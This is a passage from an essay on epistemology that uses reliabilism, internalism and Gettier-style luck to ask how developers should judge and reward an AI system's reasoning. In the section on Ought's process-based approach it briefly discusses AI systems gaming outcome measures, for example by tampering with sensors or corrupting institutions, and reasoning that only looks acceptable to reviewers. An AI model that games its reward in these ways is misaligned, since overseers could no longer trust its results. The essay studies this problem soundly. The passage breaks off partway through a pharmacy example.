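James Beebe proposed starting with the information-processing procedure the person used and then narrowing it to the broadest class of cases that can't be divided into more and less reliable groups. Dutant and Olsson objected that this may leave no difference between reliability and truth. In the fraction example, the equation *c*(9*a* + *b*) = 10*ab* divides the 360 cases into 4 where the trick always works and 356 where it never does. Since 16/64 is among the 4, the trick would count as perfectly reliable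 there, and the pupil's answer would be justified after all.

Jack Lyons avoids this result by defining the relevant type psychologically, as the complete procedure behind the belief together with any conditions that systematically affect how the person carries it out, such as the lighting when someone is looking at an object. The pupil crosses out the digits in the same way whether or not the equation holds, so the equation is irrelevant and the method is "cancelling a shared digit", with a reliability of 1.1%. This is the most promising approach for AI systems, but to apply it developers would need to know which procedure the model followed, and they can't determine this from its final answer.

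Other philosophers rely on ordinary descriptions to sort reasoning into types. Jönsson showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions and asked how each character had reached theirs. People tended to choose the same verbs, and to judge a belief more justified when they thought the process behind it was more reliable. This suggests that people share a way of sorting human reasoning, but they may not have one that suits the workings of a language model.

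Goldman later argued that we often don't need to identify the process. If Henry watches his friend Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots with roughly the same technique each time, he can reasonably conclude that she uses a fairly reliable process, even if he can't describe it. A user can judge an AI system in the same way, so the 94% in the table is useful to someone about to ask a fraction question. The figure is less useful to a developer deciding whether to reward this particular answer, because the reward may reinforce the trick.

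### Whether a good record carries over to new cases

A method may be reliable only in certain environments. Elizabeth Fricker, in *Unreliable Testimony* (2016), imagines someone who believes everything they are told but goes everywhere with a guardian angel who corrects every falsehood. This person gets no false beliefs from what others tell them, but without the angel, anyone could fool them. Fricker calls a method *robustly* reliable if it works across a good range of environments, which this person's method does not. Similarly, a language model that accepts every premise in a question will do well on a test where all the premises are true, without being robustly reliable.

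IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States. But when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark used it, only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local clinicians, according to *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025). Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, concludes that an algorithm may be only locally reliable. Agreement with clinicians is weaker evidence than patient outcomes, since the clinicians may sometimes have been wrong, but the case shows that success in one country does not guarantee success in another.

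Durán also discusses a model that predicted the risk of death and other bad outcomes from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but it reflected the different care that patients with different conditions had received. Physicians reading it would assume that it compared patients who received the same care. A hospital that used the rating to give asthma patients less care could remove what had made the rating accurate.

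Reliability can also change over time. Frise points out that weather forecasts are better than they were twenty years ago, and asks which period we should use to judge whether a belief based on a forecast is justified. Developers face this question whenever they update a model. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) discuss teams in which a person makes predictions with an AI system's help. They note that a team can be scored only once the right answers are known, and that researchers understand little about how stable such scores are when the AI system is updated or the people learn.

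The variety of cases behind a record also matters. Goldman noted that we are better justified in generalising from a random or varied sample than from a narrow one.

### Norman and the evil demon

Two other objections concern the link between reliability and justification itself. Laurence BonJour (1980) argued that a belief can come from a reliable process and still be unjustified. His example is Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against the existence of such powers, or for or against his having one. One day the power gives him the belief that the President is in New York City, with no accompanying image or feeling. The belief is true and reliably produced, but BonJour thinks it is unjustified because Norman is aware of no reason to hold it.

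Reliabilists have several replies. Lyons argues that a belief not based on inference is justified only if it comes from a system that, like eyesight, developed through learning and innate constraints. He also argues that readers assume Norman's power appeared suddenly. The verdict on Norman then seems to depend on how he got his power, which BonJour left out. Goldman suggested in 1986 that Norman's belief has some initial justification, but that other considerations defeat it.

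That reply draws on a third condition from Goldman's original paper. Jones has accurate memories of being seven, but his parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, falsely tell him that he had amnesia at that age and later developed false memories. If Jones ignores his parents, his beliefs still come from a reliable memory, but they are no longer justified. Goldman therefore added that a belief is justified only if the person had no other reliable process available that would have led them to give it up. Jones had one, because he could have taken proper account of what his parents said. Norman's case is harder because nobody has told him anything.

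The *new evil demon problem*, raised by Stewart Cohen and others in the mid-1980s, is that a belief may be justified even though the process behind it is unreliable. In the example, a demon gives people experiences exactly like ours, but the objects they seem to see do not exist. Almost all the beliefs they form from their senses are false, so on the simple theory those beliefs are unjustified. Yet these people seem to have the same evidence as we do and to use it equally well.

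Some reliabilists reply that we should judge the process by its reliability in our world, or in the conditions normal for its use, where no demon interferes. Others accept that the demon's victims lack justification but say that they are blameless, or that their inferences are still conditionally reliable. The last reply is useful for judging AI reasoning. If a model reasons carefully from forged documents, its conclusions may be false, but its inferences can be as good as they would be with genuine ones. Developers can approve of the inferences and still refuse to rely on the conclusions.

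BonJour's objection about Norman has less force when applied to a user who has evidence that an AI system is reliable. Goldman noted that if people in an imaginary world learned from experience that wishful thinking was reliable there, and based their beliefs on that lesson, their beliefs would plainly be justified. Norman's case is puzzling because he trusts a reliable process with no idea that it is reliable. A biologist who relies on AlphaFold because of its record has the evidence that Norman lacks. The objection has more force if we ask whether the system itself is justified, though a system that could give its reasons might satisfy BonJour.

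### Approved lists and endorsement

Goldman's 1979 paper also suggests an explanation of why people reject Norman's belief and accept the demon victims' beliefs. He proposed that we count a belief as justified because *we believe* the process behind it is reliable, whether or not it is. In 1992 he developed this into a two-stage theory, now often called *approved-list reliabilism*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the stages as follows:

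1. People observe how often various processes get things right, or draw conclusions about this from what they know. They form mental lists of approved and disapproved processes.
2. When they judge a particular belief, they check the process behind it against their lists. If it is on the approved list, or strongly resembles something on it, they call the belief justified. If it is on the disapproved list, they call the belief unjustified.

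Clairvoyance isn't on most people's lists of approved and disapproved ways of forming beliefs, but Norman's power resembles extrasensory perception, which many of them disapprove of, so they reject his belief even after reading that the power never fails. The demon's victims use eyesight, which is on the approved list, so people accept their beliefs although they know eyesight is useless in the victims' world.

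This theory is the closest philosophical model of what a reviewer does when endorsing an AI system's reasoning. The reviewer recognises a step as the kind that usually works and approves it without waiting to see the result. On this account, endorsement relies on past results. The reviewer, or the people who taught the reviewer, once learned that dividing the top and bottom of a fraction by the same number works, and the list of approved kinds of step saves the reviewer from learning it again. This makes endorsement useful when nobody can check the answer yet.

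It also explains how endorsement can go wrong. A careless reviewer might approve crossing out the sixes in 16/64 because it looks very like crossing out the zeros in 10/20. A method may also be on the list because it worked well when humans used it. People who cite a page number have usually looked at the page, so a precise reference is normally a good sign, but a language model can write an equally precise reference without having looked at anything.

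Approved lists also work poorly for new methods. In Goldman's 1979 version, we call a belief justified if and only if it comes from a process we have already approved or one very like it. A method unlike any on the list would therefore never be approved, however often it was right. In the two-list version, a method that resembles nothing on either list is neither approved nor rejected. Suppose an AI system found a new way to predict earthquakes and was right 99 times out of 100. Reviewers who judged it only by their lists would have no grounds for endorsing it, and if it reminded them of astrology, they would reject it. To correct this, they would have to go back to the first stage, test the method's results and update the list, so endorsement of a new method has to wait for outcome data.

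Reviewers' lists may differ too. On one version of the theory, whether it is true to say that someone is justified depends on the list of the person saying it. Two reviewers with different lists could then reach opposite verdicts on the same reasoning and both be correct. Developers who train a system on reviewers' approval would have to decide whose list to use.

Fricker applies the idea to knowledge instead of justification. In her example, Cyril's wife Maud has always been honest but has recently begun an affair. Maud often works late and truthfully tells Cyril so. On other evenings she sees her lover and tells Cyril she was working, and he can't tell the difference. Fricker thinks that when Maud tells the truth, Cyril knows she was at the office, although she could easily have been lying and he would still have believed her. Fricker concludes that a person can gain knowledge when an approved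 method works normally and gives a true belief, even if the method is not reliable in that situation. The method's general reliability is needed only to explain how it got on the approved list.

Not everyone will share her intuition about Cyril. Her view would be risky as a policy for AI systems, because reviewers would keep endorsing a method that worked in most places but failed where people were using it. A company choosing a model needs to know how reliable it is in the company's own setting.

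### Computational reliabilism

Philosophers have also applied reliabilism to computers. Durán and Nico Formanek began with simulations, such as climate models, that run through far more steps than any person could check. If scientists had to check every step before believing a result, they could never believe one. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) proposes *computational reliabilism*, the view that a person is justified in believing a result if the belief comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time.

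They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program solves the equations correctly, and validation checks its results against measurements of the real world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several models with different structures and see whether they give the same result. If they do, it is less likely to be an accident of one model's assumptions.
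- **A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.** Researchers tend to keep techniques that have worked and drop those that have failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this a rather weak source by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Durán and Formanek also depart from Goldman, who did not require people to show that a reliable process is reliable before they could be justified in using it. They agree that a scientist can be justified in believing a result without first showing this, but they also expect scientists to give reasons for trusting the methods used to check the simulation. For example, a simulation that depends on random numbers is only as good as the program that generates them. Each check may need a further check, and they admit they can't say where the series ends.

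Durán extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types of *reliability indicator*. The first is technical performance, such as accuracy, error rates and behaviour on unfamiliar data. The second is how well the algorithm draws on scientific knowledge and expertise. The third is how scientific communities test, debate and accept or reject its outputs. Durán is concerned with the algorithm's tendency to give true outputs, and its past record is only part of the evidence for this. No indicator is conclusive, and their importance varies with how the algorithm is used.

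Durán's main example is a 2016 system by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When Wu and Zhang retrained the system on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán argues that the system's output does not justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal, however accurate the system is, because it has no connection to what researchers know about crime.

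This verdict goes beyond simple reliabilism. If the system would pick out criminals among new people 95% of the time, Goldman's original theory would give little reason to reject its outputs. A simple reliabilist can still object that good results on one collection of photographs don't show this, and Durán doubts that the system would do as well on a larger and more diverse set. If that is the only problem, scientific knowledge matters because it helps predict whether the system will stay accurate on new people. If the outputs would be unjustified even with a perfect record on new people, then justification requires something besides reliability, and Durán's definition, on which an output is justified if and only if it comes from a reliable algorithm, is incomplete. The first reading fits his definition better.

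Computational reliabilism concerns whether a user is justified in believing a system's output. It does not require the system to have beliefs or its reasoning to be sound. A doctor might be justified in believing a diagnosis without reading the system's reasoning, because the system has a good record, specialists have tested it, and it works on patients like hers. A developer could not use the same evidence to decide which of two pieces of reasoning deserved the higher reward, unless the developer could identify the method behind each and had a separate record for each method.

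## The view that good reasoning is reasoning someone can inspect

Even without a separate record for each method, a developer can read the reasoning and judge it on its merits. Internalists about justification give a philosophical argument for judging reasoning this way. They hold that two people who are alike internally are justified in believing the same things, however much their surroundings differ. Their standard example is Norman, a clairvoyant whose power never fails but who has no reason to trust it. They use him to argue that reliability is not enough for justification.

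### What counts as internal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes two main ways to define what is internal to a thinker. For *accessibilists*, it is whatever the thinker can find by reflection or introspection. For *mentalists*, it is the thinker's mental life, which may include things that reflection can't reach. Suppose a juror has a memory of the defendant that no amount of reflection would bring back. A mentalist could count that memory as bearing on what she is justified in believing, but an accessibilist could not.

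Accessibilism and mentalism have rough parallels in the inspection of language models. A reviewer guided by accessibilism would be content with the reasons the model can state. One guided by mentalism would also want to study the model's internal activity, which might reveal information that influenced the answer but never appeared in the chain of thought.

Accessibilists also disagree about how much a thinker must have access to. The modest view requires access only to the grounds of a belief, while the stronger view also requires the thinker to be able to tell whether those grounds are good enough. Endorsement requires the stronger kind of access. A reviewer who reads a pupil's claim that 12/24 equals 1/4 because the twos cancel has access to the pupil's reason, but can't review the work properly without also seeing that the reason is bad.

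### Responsibility and guidance

Much of internalism's appeal comes from the idea that people are responsible for what they believe. Laurence BonJour thought Norman's belief unjustified because Norman had neglected a duty to reflect critically on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out an argument of this kind:

1. If two people are internally alike and form the same beliefs in the same ways, one is blameless if and only if the other is.
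2. Someone who is blameless for a belief has not failed in any epistemic duty by forming it.
3. A person has justification for a belief when she can form it without failing in her epistemic duties.
4. So people who are internally alike have justification for the same beliefs.

Externalists often reject the second step, because an excuse is not the same as a justification. A nurse who gives the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle is blameless, but she still gave the wrong drug. Perhaps someone who reasons carefully from false information similarly has only an excuse for the resulting belief.

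Internalists also argue that a standard of justification should be one a thinker can follow. Critics reply that hardly any rule can be followed perfectly, since someone told to turn the radio down when it is too loud can misjudge whether it is too loud. Still, some rules are easier to follow than others. An annotator marking a forecast for 2050 can follow the rule "check whether a cited study was a randomised trial" more easily than "give the right answer", because the outcome is not yet known.

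### Surviving critical reflection

In *Why Justification Matters*, Declan Smithies asks what we need the concept of justification for. He starts from William Alston's suggestion that the concept took hold because people challenge one another's beliefs and respond to such challenges. Alston wrote, "A justified belief is one that could survive a critical reflection." A belief can therefore be justified without having been tested, as long as it could pass.

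Smithies turns this into two definitions:

- A person's belief that *p* is justified if and only if it would survive ideal critical reflection on its actual basis.
- A person has justification to believe that *p* if and only if they would believe it after ideal critical reflection, on a basis they actually have.

The first is an account of doxastic justification and the second of propositional justification. The words "actual basis" matter in the first because a person could reflect on an unjustified belief, find a better reason for it and keep it. Miss Not, the juror who judged the defendant by his looks, might reflect, remember the evidence and still think him guilty, but her original belief was unjustified.

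Ideal reflection doesn't bring new facts. If it did, only true beliefs would survive and justification would be the same thing as truth. The ideal thinker works with the information the real one has, gaps and errors included, and believes a proposition if and only if there is justification to believe that there is justification for it. Writing J*p* for "one has justification to believe that *p*", Smithies argues:

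1. J*p* if and only if one would believe *p* after ideal critical reflection.
2. One would believe *p* after ideal critical reflection if and only if JJ*p*.
3. So J*p* if and only if JJ*p*.

The conclusion is a strong form of accessibilism, on which anyone who has good enough reason to believe something also has good enough reason to believe that they have such reason. Smithies admits that the account is somewhat circular, since he explains ideal reflection in terms of justification. He replies that it is still informative, because it makes the substantive claim that beliefs which match our justified reflections are themselves justified.

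Smithies accepts that everyone already has justification to believe every truth of logic and mathematics, because ideal reflection would uncover them all, though most people are in no position to use that justification. On this view, a model that guesses a theorem has the same propositional justification as a mathematician who proves it. They differ only in the basis of their belief, so in mathematics an inspector would need to examine that basis.

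### How far a reviewer can stand in

Nobody can hire Smithies's ideal thinker. Developers hire annotators, who differ from the ideal in several ways.

One limit on inspection is the reviewer's ability. Gottlob Frege built his system of logic on a principle he called Axiom V, and Bertrand Russell showed that it led to a contradiction. Frege's belief in the axiom was justified by ordinary standards, but it would not have survived ideal reflection. Smithies suggests that when we call such a belief justified, we mean that it comes close enough to the ideal given normal human limits. A human reviewer's approval has to be understood in the same way, since a panel of good logicians could easily have endorsed Axiom V before Russell's discovery.

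Ideal reflection also keeps the thinker's evidence fixed, whereas a reviewer usually knows more or less than the model. An annotator with the answer key will mark down a sensible inference from misleading evidence, such as Smith's in Gettier's ten coins case. An annotator who knows less chemistry than the model may be unable to tell whether a step has any support.

The last difference concerns the basis of the belief, which even an ideal reflector could get wrong. Smithies refers to Jonathan Schaffer's *debasing demon*, which secretly changes the reason why a person holds a belief. The belief becomes unjustified, but the person still has justification to think it is justified. A reviewer reading a chain of thought is in a similar position, since the written steps need not be the actual basis of the answer.

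These limits make approval weaker evidence than rejection. If a reviewer finds a real mistake that the conclusion depends on, that reasoning would not survive ideal reflection, but if the reviewer finds none, a better reviewer still might. More time, more reviewers and better tools bring approval closer to the ideal, though nobody can say exactly how close.

Following Tyler Burge, Smithies says that critical reflection matters because the capacity for it makes someone a person who can answer for their beliefs. He doesn't claim that it makes people more accurate. It may weed out fallacies, prejudice and wishful thinking, but he thinks there are possible worlds in which irrational habits work better. This limits what his account offers a developer, who wants endorsed reasoning mostly because it should lead to better answers. On Smithies's account, whether it does depends on what the world is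 like.

### Trusting a telescope before it has worked

Ought, an organisation that was building an AI research assistant called Elicit, applied this view to AI in April 2022. It placed machine learning systems on a spectrum, from those that engineers optimise as a whole for their final results to those that divide a task into steps people can understand and supervise directly. MuZero, a game-playing program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi, is near the first end. One of its parts looks like a model of the game, but engineers trained all the parts together to win, so that part need not represent the game in a way people can interpret.

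Ought pointed out that people often trust things with no record of success. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they had built it from well-understood modules and had a well-understood plan for deploying it. Archaeologists trust their dates for the earliest stone tools because they can reason about the surrounding sediment, whose iron-bearing minerals record the state of the earth's magnetic field.

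A reliabilist can reply that the modules were well understood partly because engineers had tested modules like them. This seems right, so Ought's examples show that inspection still depends on past results, but lets people combine results about the parts to judge a whole that nobody has tried.

Ought's example was a review of the evidence on iron supplements. The reviewer clarifies the question, searches for papers, and checks whether each one studied similar people, was a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of such trials, and had an acceptable risk of bias. The reviewer then discards the papers that fail and summarises the rest. If none remain, the reviewer relaxes the question and searches again. Each step is small enough for a person to demonstrate or correct, so developers could train a system on the steps without knowing whether iron helps.

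The first of Ought's two reasons for preferring this approach was that outcome data is often missing. Someone who wants to know the effects of a vaccine or a policy over thirty years can't wait that long to train a system. But outcome data is plentiful for tasks such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in short conversations. If developers train only on outcomes, Ought argued, AI will get better at persuasion and engagement faster than at forecasting and policy, where it is most needed.

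The second reason was that systems can game outcome measures. Designers can't fully specify what they want, so they reward a stand-in that doesn't completely distinguish things that are good from things that only seem good. Ought expected that a capable enough system would eventually tamper with sensors or corrupt institutions if that were an easier way to raise its score. This is harder to do when people understand what each part of the system does and why. But reviewers' approval is also a measure that a system can game.

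Ought conceded that engineers can almost always improve a system on any single measure by optimising it end to end, and that as they do so, its parts stop making sense on their own. Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems, then moved to end-to-end training, which did much better on standard benchmarks. Ought hoped that a process-based system might stay understandable by rejecting changes that made its parts harder to understand. A reader of Ought's post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, asked why anyone maintaining such a system would include that rule under strong pressure to optimise for results. The same reader thought modular systems were more likely to win on price, since a developer could train one general vision component and reuse it in many machines.

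Ought had worried that DeepMind and OpenAI preferred outcome training and were better equipped for it, but both soon published large studies of step-by-step feedback. Jon Uesato, whom Ought credited with some of its ideas, led DeepMind's study. Outcome training has nonetheless done very well where answers are easy to check, as in coding and maths, and step labels are still expensive.

None of this tests Ought's first argument. Uesato et al. and Lightman et al. both used maths problems with known answers, which favour outcome training. A fair test would need questions whose answers are unavailable during training but become known later. Running it on the thirty-year questions Ought had in mind would take years.

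### Whose access matters

Accessibilists ask whether a person can access the reasons for their belief. With an AI system, the reasons might need to be accessible to the model, to the reviewer who endorsed its reasoning, or to the user who acts on the answer.

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that language models lack *reflective knowledge*, which requires a justified true belief and an awareness of why it is well-founded. Someone who accepts that there are transfinite numbers (infinite numbers of different sizes) because mathematicians say so is relying on a trustworthy source, and only someone who understands the proof can justify the claim. Hila compares language models to the person relying on a trustworthy source. They generalise well from data, but they can't evaluate evidence for themselves or reflect on why what they have learned is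 well-founded, so they pass on information that people have already justified.

Hila's description of models as transmitters looks weaker now than in 2024, because a model can write a new proof that Lean confirms without any person having justified the result beforehand. Hila also says that models can suggest new hypotheses, but that people must be able to explain and validate them before they count as knowledge. This point holds up better. If the mathematician who found OpenAI's paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible accepted the result, he would be deferring to Lean, however certain the check was.

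Hila accepts that users can't inspect everything. A commuter crosses a bridge without knowing any structural engineering, and the engineer relies on equations that someone else proved. Under what Hila calls *collective justification*, each person has a duty to understand the reasons in their own area of responsibility and to keep checking that their sources for everything else are reliable. This suggests that a user may rely on an AI system's answer without reading its reasons, provided that someone competent has examined reasons of that kind. Hila fears that everyone will assume someone else has examined them. If experts also start accepting answers because the model is usually right, users will no longer be relying on anyone who understands the reasons.

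### Whether a model has beliefs to justify

Epistemic justification may not apply to language models, because it is ordinarily a property of beliefs and a language model may not have any. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, note that models appear to know things, and that knowing normally involves believing. But people can learn from a dictionary or from animal tracks in the snow, even though neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything, so learning from a model doesn't show that it has knowledge.

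One argument holds that a language model trained only to predict text has no beliefs. Beliefs are supposed to be true, so a false one is defective. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it has not. The model's internal states are supposed to help predict text. Even if those states represent the world, a false representation that improved the predictions would be doing what it is supposed to do.

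Further training may give some of a model's internal states the function of being true if developers reward truthful answers, connect the model to a camera, or choose training text for its truth. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such models might well have beliefs, but they acknowledge a difficulty for their proposal, since human raters reward what they believe to be true. The same worry applies to endorsement. If raters reward reasoning steps for looking acceptable, the states behind those steps may acquire the function of looking acceptable.

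The same paper contains a measure of how strongly a model believes a proposition. The researchers ask whether *p* is the case, add up the probabilities of every way of saying yes, and divide by the total for yes and no together:

cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*)),

where as(*p*) is the probability of assent and ds(*p*) the probability of dissent. A model that would agree with probability 0.6, disagree with probability 0.2 and otherwise avoid the question has a credence of 0.75. The measure captures only revealed belief, and would fail for a model that had learned to lie. It also gives no indication of why the model assents, so it cannot show whether a belief is justified.

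DeVilling (2025), in the single-author preprint *The Polite Liar*, tries to avoid the question of what happens inside a model. This functional approach requires only that a model's outputs work as claims. If a model without tracking data generates the claim that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday, that claim is unjustified, whatever happens inside the model. A reviewer can judge this without a theory of machine minds, which is enough for most practical purposes. The approach still depends on some account of what evidence the model has, which is easy to give for a parcel and much harder for a fact absorbed in training.

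Specialists disagree about whether models know anything. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of whom considered themselves philosophers and just over a third computer scientists.

| Question | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Could they, in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

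The groups were small, at roughly 53 and 38 people, and the models of 2024 were much weaker than today's. The disagreement partly reflects different ideas of knowledge. About half of the computer scientists accepted a definition of knowledge as true belief, and about half of the philosophers rejected it. The most popular definition among philosophers, supported by 62%, required a belief to come from intellectual virtue, while 47% supported defining knowledge as justified true belief.

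### Whether inspection asks too much

If a justified belief needed a second justified belief that the first was justified, small children and animals would have no justified beliefs, since they can't think about justification. Adults would have none either, because the second belief would need a third to support it, and so on for ever. BonJour's early theory faced this problem because he required the thinker to believe an argument showing that the belief was likely to be true. Smithies avoids it by requiring only that justification exist at each level, whether or not the thinker uses it. An infant's belief can then be justified if an idealised version of the infant would keep it.

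This handles the case of the infant, but it makes the theory less useful as a guide to supervision. Reviewers can only approve reasons that someone has stated, and some real abilities come without any. People who sort newly hatched chicks by sex can be very accurate without knowing how they do it. In a case by Amia Srinivasan, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also discusses, a young British woman of Arab descent leaves a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist. She is right because she has picked up on subtle cues, but she can't name any of them. Srinivasan thinks the woman knows that her host is racist. A developer who rewarded only stated reasons would discourage this sort of sensitivity and could not reward a system like AlphaFold at all.

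Forgotten evidence causes a related problem. Sally believes that broccoli is healthy but no longer remembers why. In one version, she read it somewhere reputable. In the other, she got it from a source she should have distrusted. Her present mental state is the same in both. An internalist who looks only at the present must therefore judge the two beliefs equally justified, so Sally could improve a bad belief by forgetting where it came from. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman accept something like this and say that the conscious quality of her recollection may now justify the belief. Language models are often in Sally's position. A model may output a fact with no trace of whether it came from a medical textbook or an advertisement, and a reviewer can't tell from reading it.

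### Good reasons and false conclusions

Reasoning can also pass inspection and still reach a false conclusion. Someone brought up in an isolated community may accept its traditions about witchcraft, have no access to evidence against them, and find nothing wrong on reflection. The victims of the evil demon reason impeccably about objects that don't exist. BonJour himself wrote that if justified beliefs were not more likely to be true, justification would be "irrelevant to our main cognitive goal and of dubious worth".

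Internalists can answer that no way of reasoning protects people from evidence they don't have. The developer still has to decide whether to reward such reasoning, and knowing what went wrong helps. Suppose a system follows Ought's procedure on iron supplements and reaches a false conclusion because one of the trials was fraudulent. A reviewer can see which step relied on that trial, correct the premise, and keep the method. When the journal retracts the trial, the reviewer can also find the other conclusions that depended on it. If the system had shown no steps, its developers would know only that the answer was wrong.

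## The view that an answer must be right because of its reasoning

Suppose the review of iron supplements had reached a true conclusion despite the fraudulent trial. The fraud exaggerated the benefit of iron, but a recording error in another trial understated it by about as much, so the two cancelled out. A reviewer would approve the steps, but the reasoning would not explain why the conclusion was true. Some epistemologists therefore want a belief to be true *because* it is well-founded, not just both true and well-founded.

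Ernest Sosa explained the idea with archery in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007). A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows the archer's skill, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. Suppose a skilled archer shoots well, one gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and another blows it back. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Sosa counts a belief as apt if it is true because of the believer's competence, and he takes apt belief to be the basic kind of knowledge. Similarly, Smith reasoned competently about the ten coins and his belief was true, but not because of his competence.

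### Conditions meant to exclude luck

Before Sosa's account, philosophers had proposed several other accounts of what a Gettier case lacks. The simplest is that knowledge can't rest on a false premise. This explains why Smith, who reasoned from the false premise that Jones would get the job, lacks knowledge, but *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems* (Zagzebski 1994) describes a case that it misses. A patient has all the symptoms of virus X and very high levels of antibodies against it, and no other known virus fits the symptoms. His doctor concludes from these true premises that he has virus X. But an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies are left over from an old infection. The patient has also just caught virus X, too recently for it to have had any effect. The diagnosis is true and rests on no false premise, yet the doctor doesn't know that he has virus X.

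Robert Nozick's *sensitivity* condition (1981) requires that if the proposition had been false, the person would not have believed it. The doctor's belief is not sensitive, because she would have made the same diagnosis if the patient had not caught virus X. But the condition also excludes beliefs that seem to be knowledge. In Sosa's example, someone drops a rubbish bag down the chute of a tall building and believes that it will soon be in the basement. They would still have believed this if the bag had snagged on the way down, so their belief is not sensitive. Yet most of us would say that they know where the bag is going.

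Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard preferred a condition called *safety*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as the condition that if the person were to believe the proposition, it would be true. This means the belief could not easily have been false. The belief about the rubbish bag is safe because bags hardly ever snag. The doctor's belief is unsafe because the patient could easily have caught virus X a week later.

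Juan Comesaña objected that some knowledge is unsafe. In his example, Judy stands at a crossroads directing guests to a Halloween party down the road to the left. The host doesn't want Michael to come, so if Michael appears, Judy will give him the same directions and then phone the host, who will move the party to another house. A guest nearly comes disguised as Michael but changes his mind, and Judy directs him to the party. He seems to know where it is, but he could easily have formed the same belief and been wrong.

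The view that apt belief is knowledge also faces a counterexample. A driver passes through a region with three barn façades for every real barn. He happens to look at a real one and believes it is a barn. His good eyesight explains why he is right, so his belief is apt. Many philosophers, including Zagzebski, still say that he doesn't know it is a barn, since he would have thought the same about a façade. Sosa accepts that the driver has knowledge of the basic kind.

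### Zagzebski's recipe for new cases

Zagzebski argued that these difficulties were to be expected. Suppose knowledge is true belief plus some further property, such as justification, and the property makes truth likely without guaranteeing it. Then anyone can construct a Gettier case:

1. Start with a belief that has enough of the property for knowledge but is false. Such a belief must be possible, because the property doesn't guarantee truth.
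2. Attribute its falsity to bad luck. If something systematic explained it, philosophers could build that into the definition of the property.
3. Add some good luck, unrelated to the property, that makes the belief true after all.

Her example is Mary, who comes home, sees a man in her husband's usual chair in dim light, and believes her husband is in the living room. She has often recognised him in these conditions, and her eyes are working as well as usual. This time the man is her husband's brother, who she has every reason to think is in Australia. Her belief is justified but false. Now suppose her husband is sitting on the other side of the room, where she can't see him. Her belief is then true and exactly as justified as before, but she doesn't know he is there.

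The recipe works against internalists and reliabilists, and against Alvin Plantinga, who required that a person's faculties work properly in a suitable environment. But it does not work against sensitivity, safety or aptness, because no false belief can have any of these properties. A safe belief, for instance, is one the person would hold only if it were true, so a false belief cannot be safe. Critics have to use other kinds of example against these conditions, such as the rubbish bag, the Halloween party and the barns.

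This immunity makes the conditions harder to use in supervision. A reviewer who certified that a conclusion was safe would also be certifying that it was true, and so would need to know the answer already. Justification is easier to certify because a justified conclusion can still be false.

Zagzebski described three responses. Philosophers could say that only true beliefs are justified, which few accept. They could loosen the connection between justification and truth so far that lucky successes count as knowledge. Or they could accept that a definition of knowledge must always mention luck. In her view, the problem arises because justification requires only a way of thinking that *usually* leads to the truth, while knowledge requires reaching the truth "via the right cognitive path" each time.

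### Plausible reasons and adequate reasons

The difference between a reason that merely looks good and one that secures the truth can also be put in logical terms, as Egré, Marty and Renne (2014), in *Knowledge, Justification, and Reason-Based Belief*, showed. They write *r*:φ for "*r* is a reason to believe φ", *r* on its own for "*r* is an adequate reason", and B for "the agent believes that". Two of their axioms are

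*r*:φ → (*r* → φ)

*r*:φ → (B*r* → Bφ).

The first axiom implies that whatever an adequate reason supports is true. The second implies that someone who believes a reason is adequate also believes whatever it supports.

Let *r* be Smith's evidence, which supports the claim that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket. In this logic, a reason also supports whatever follows from the claims it supports, so *r* supports the claim that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith believes that *r* is adequate, so he believes both claims. But Jones won't get the job, so *r* supports a false claim and, by the first axiom, is not adequate. Smith's second belief is therefore true, but he has no adequate reason for it. Egré and colleagues conclude that Gettier refuted only the internalist version of justified true belief, and that we can still equate knowledge with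 true belief based on adequate reasons.

A reason might support only truths and still not be adequate. If a stopped clock shows ten past four when it happens to be ten past four, its reading supports nothing false, but the reading is still a bad reason to believe that is the time. So a reviewer can't show that a reason is adequate just by finding that the conclusions it supports are true.

Egré and colleagues deliberately left "adequate" undefined, and they accept that any definition might presuppose the idea of knowledge. This makes their account less useful to a reviewer, who needs to recognise an adequate reason on the page. Formal proof is an exception because, as they point out, the adequacy of a fully formalised proof depends only on its form, so a program such as Lean can check it. No such check exists for a diagnosis or a stock count.

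### A reward that pays for cancelled errors

The same gap affects rewards, even when developers score both the steps and the answer. Suppose a hospital pharmacy asks a model how many tablets arrived in a delivery. The model reasons as follows:

1. The delivery note lists 40 boxes.
2. The supplier's catalogue gives 24 tablets per box.
3. 40 × 24 = 960, so 960 tablets arrived.

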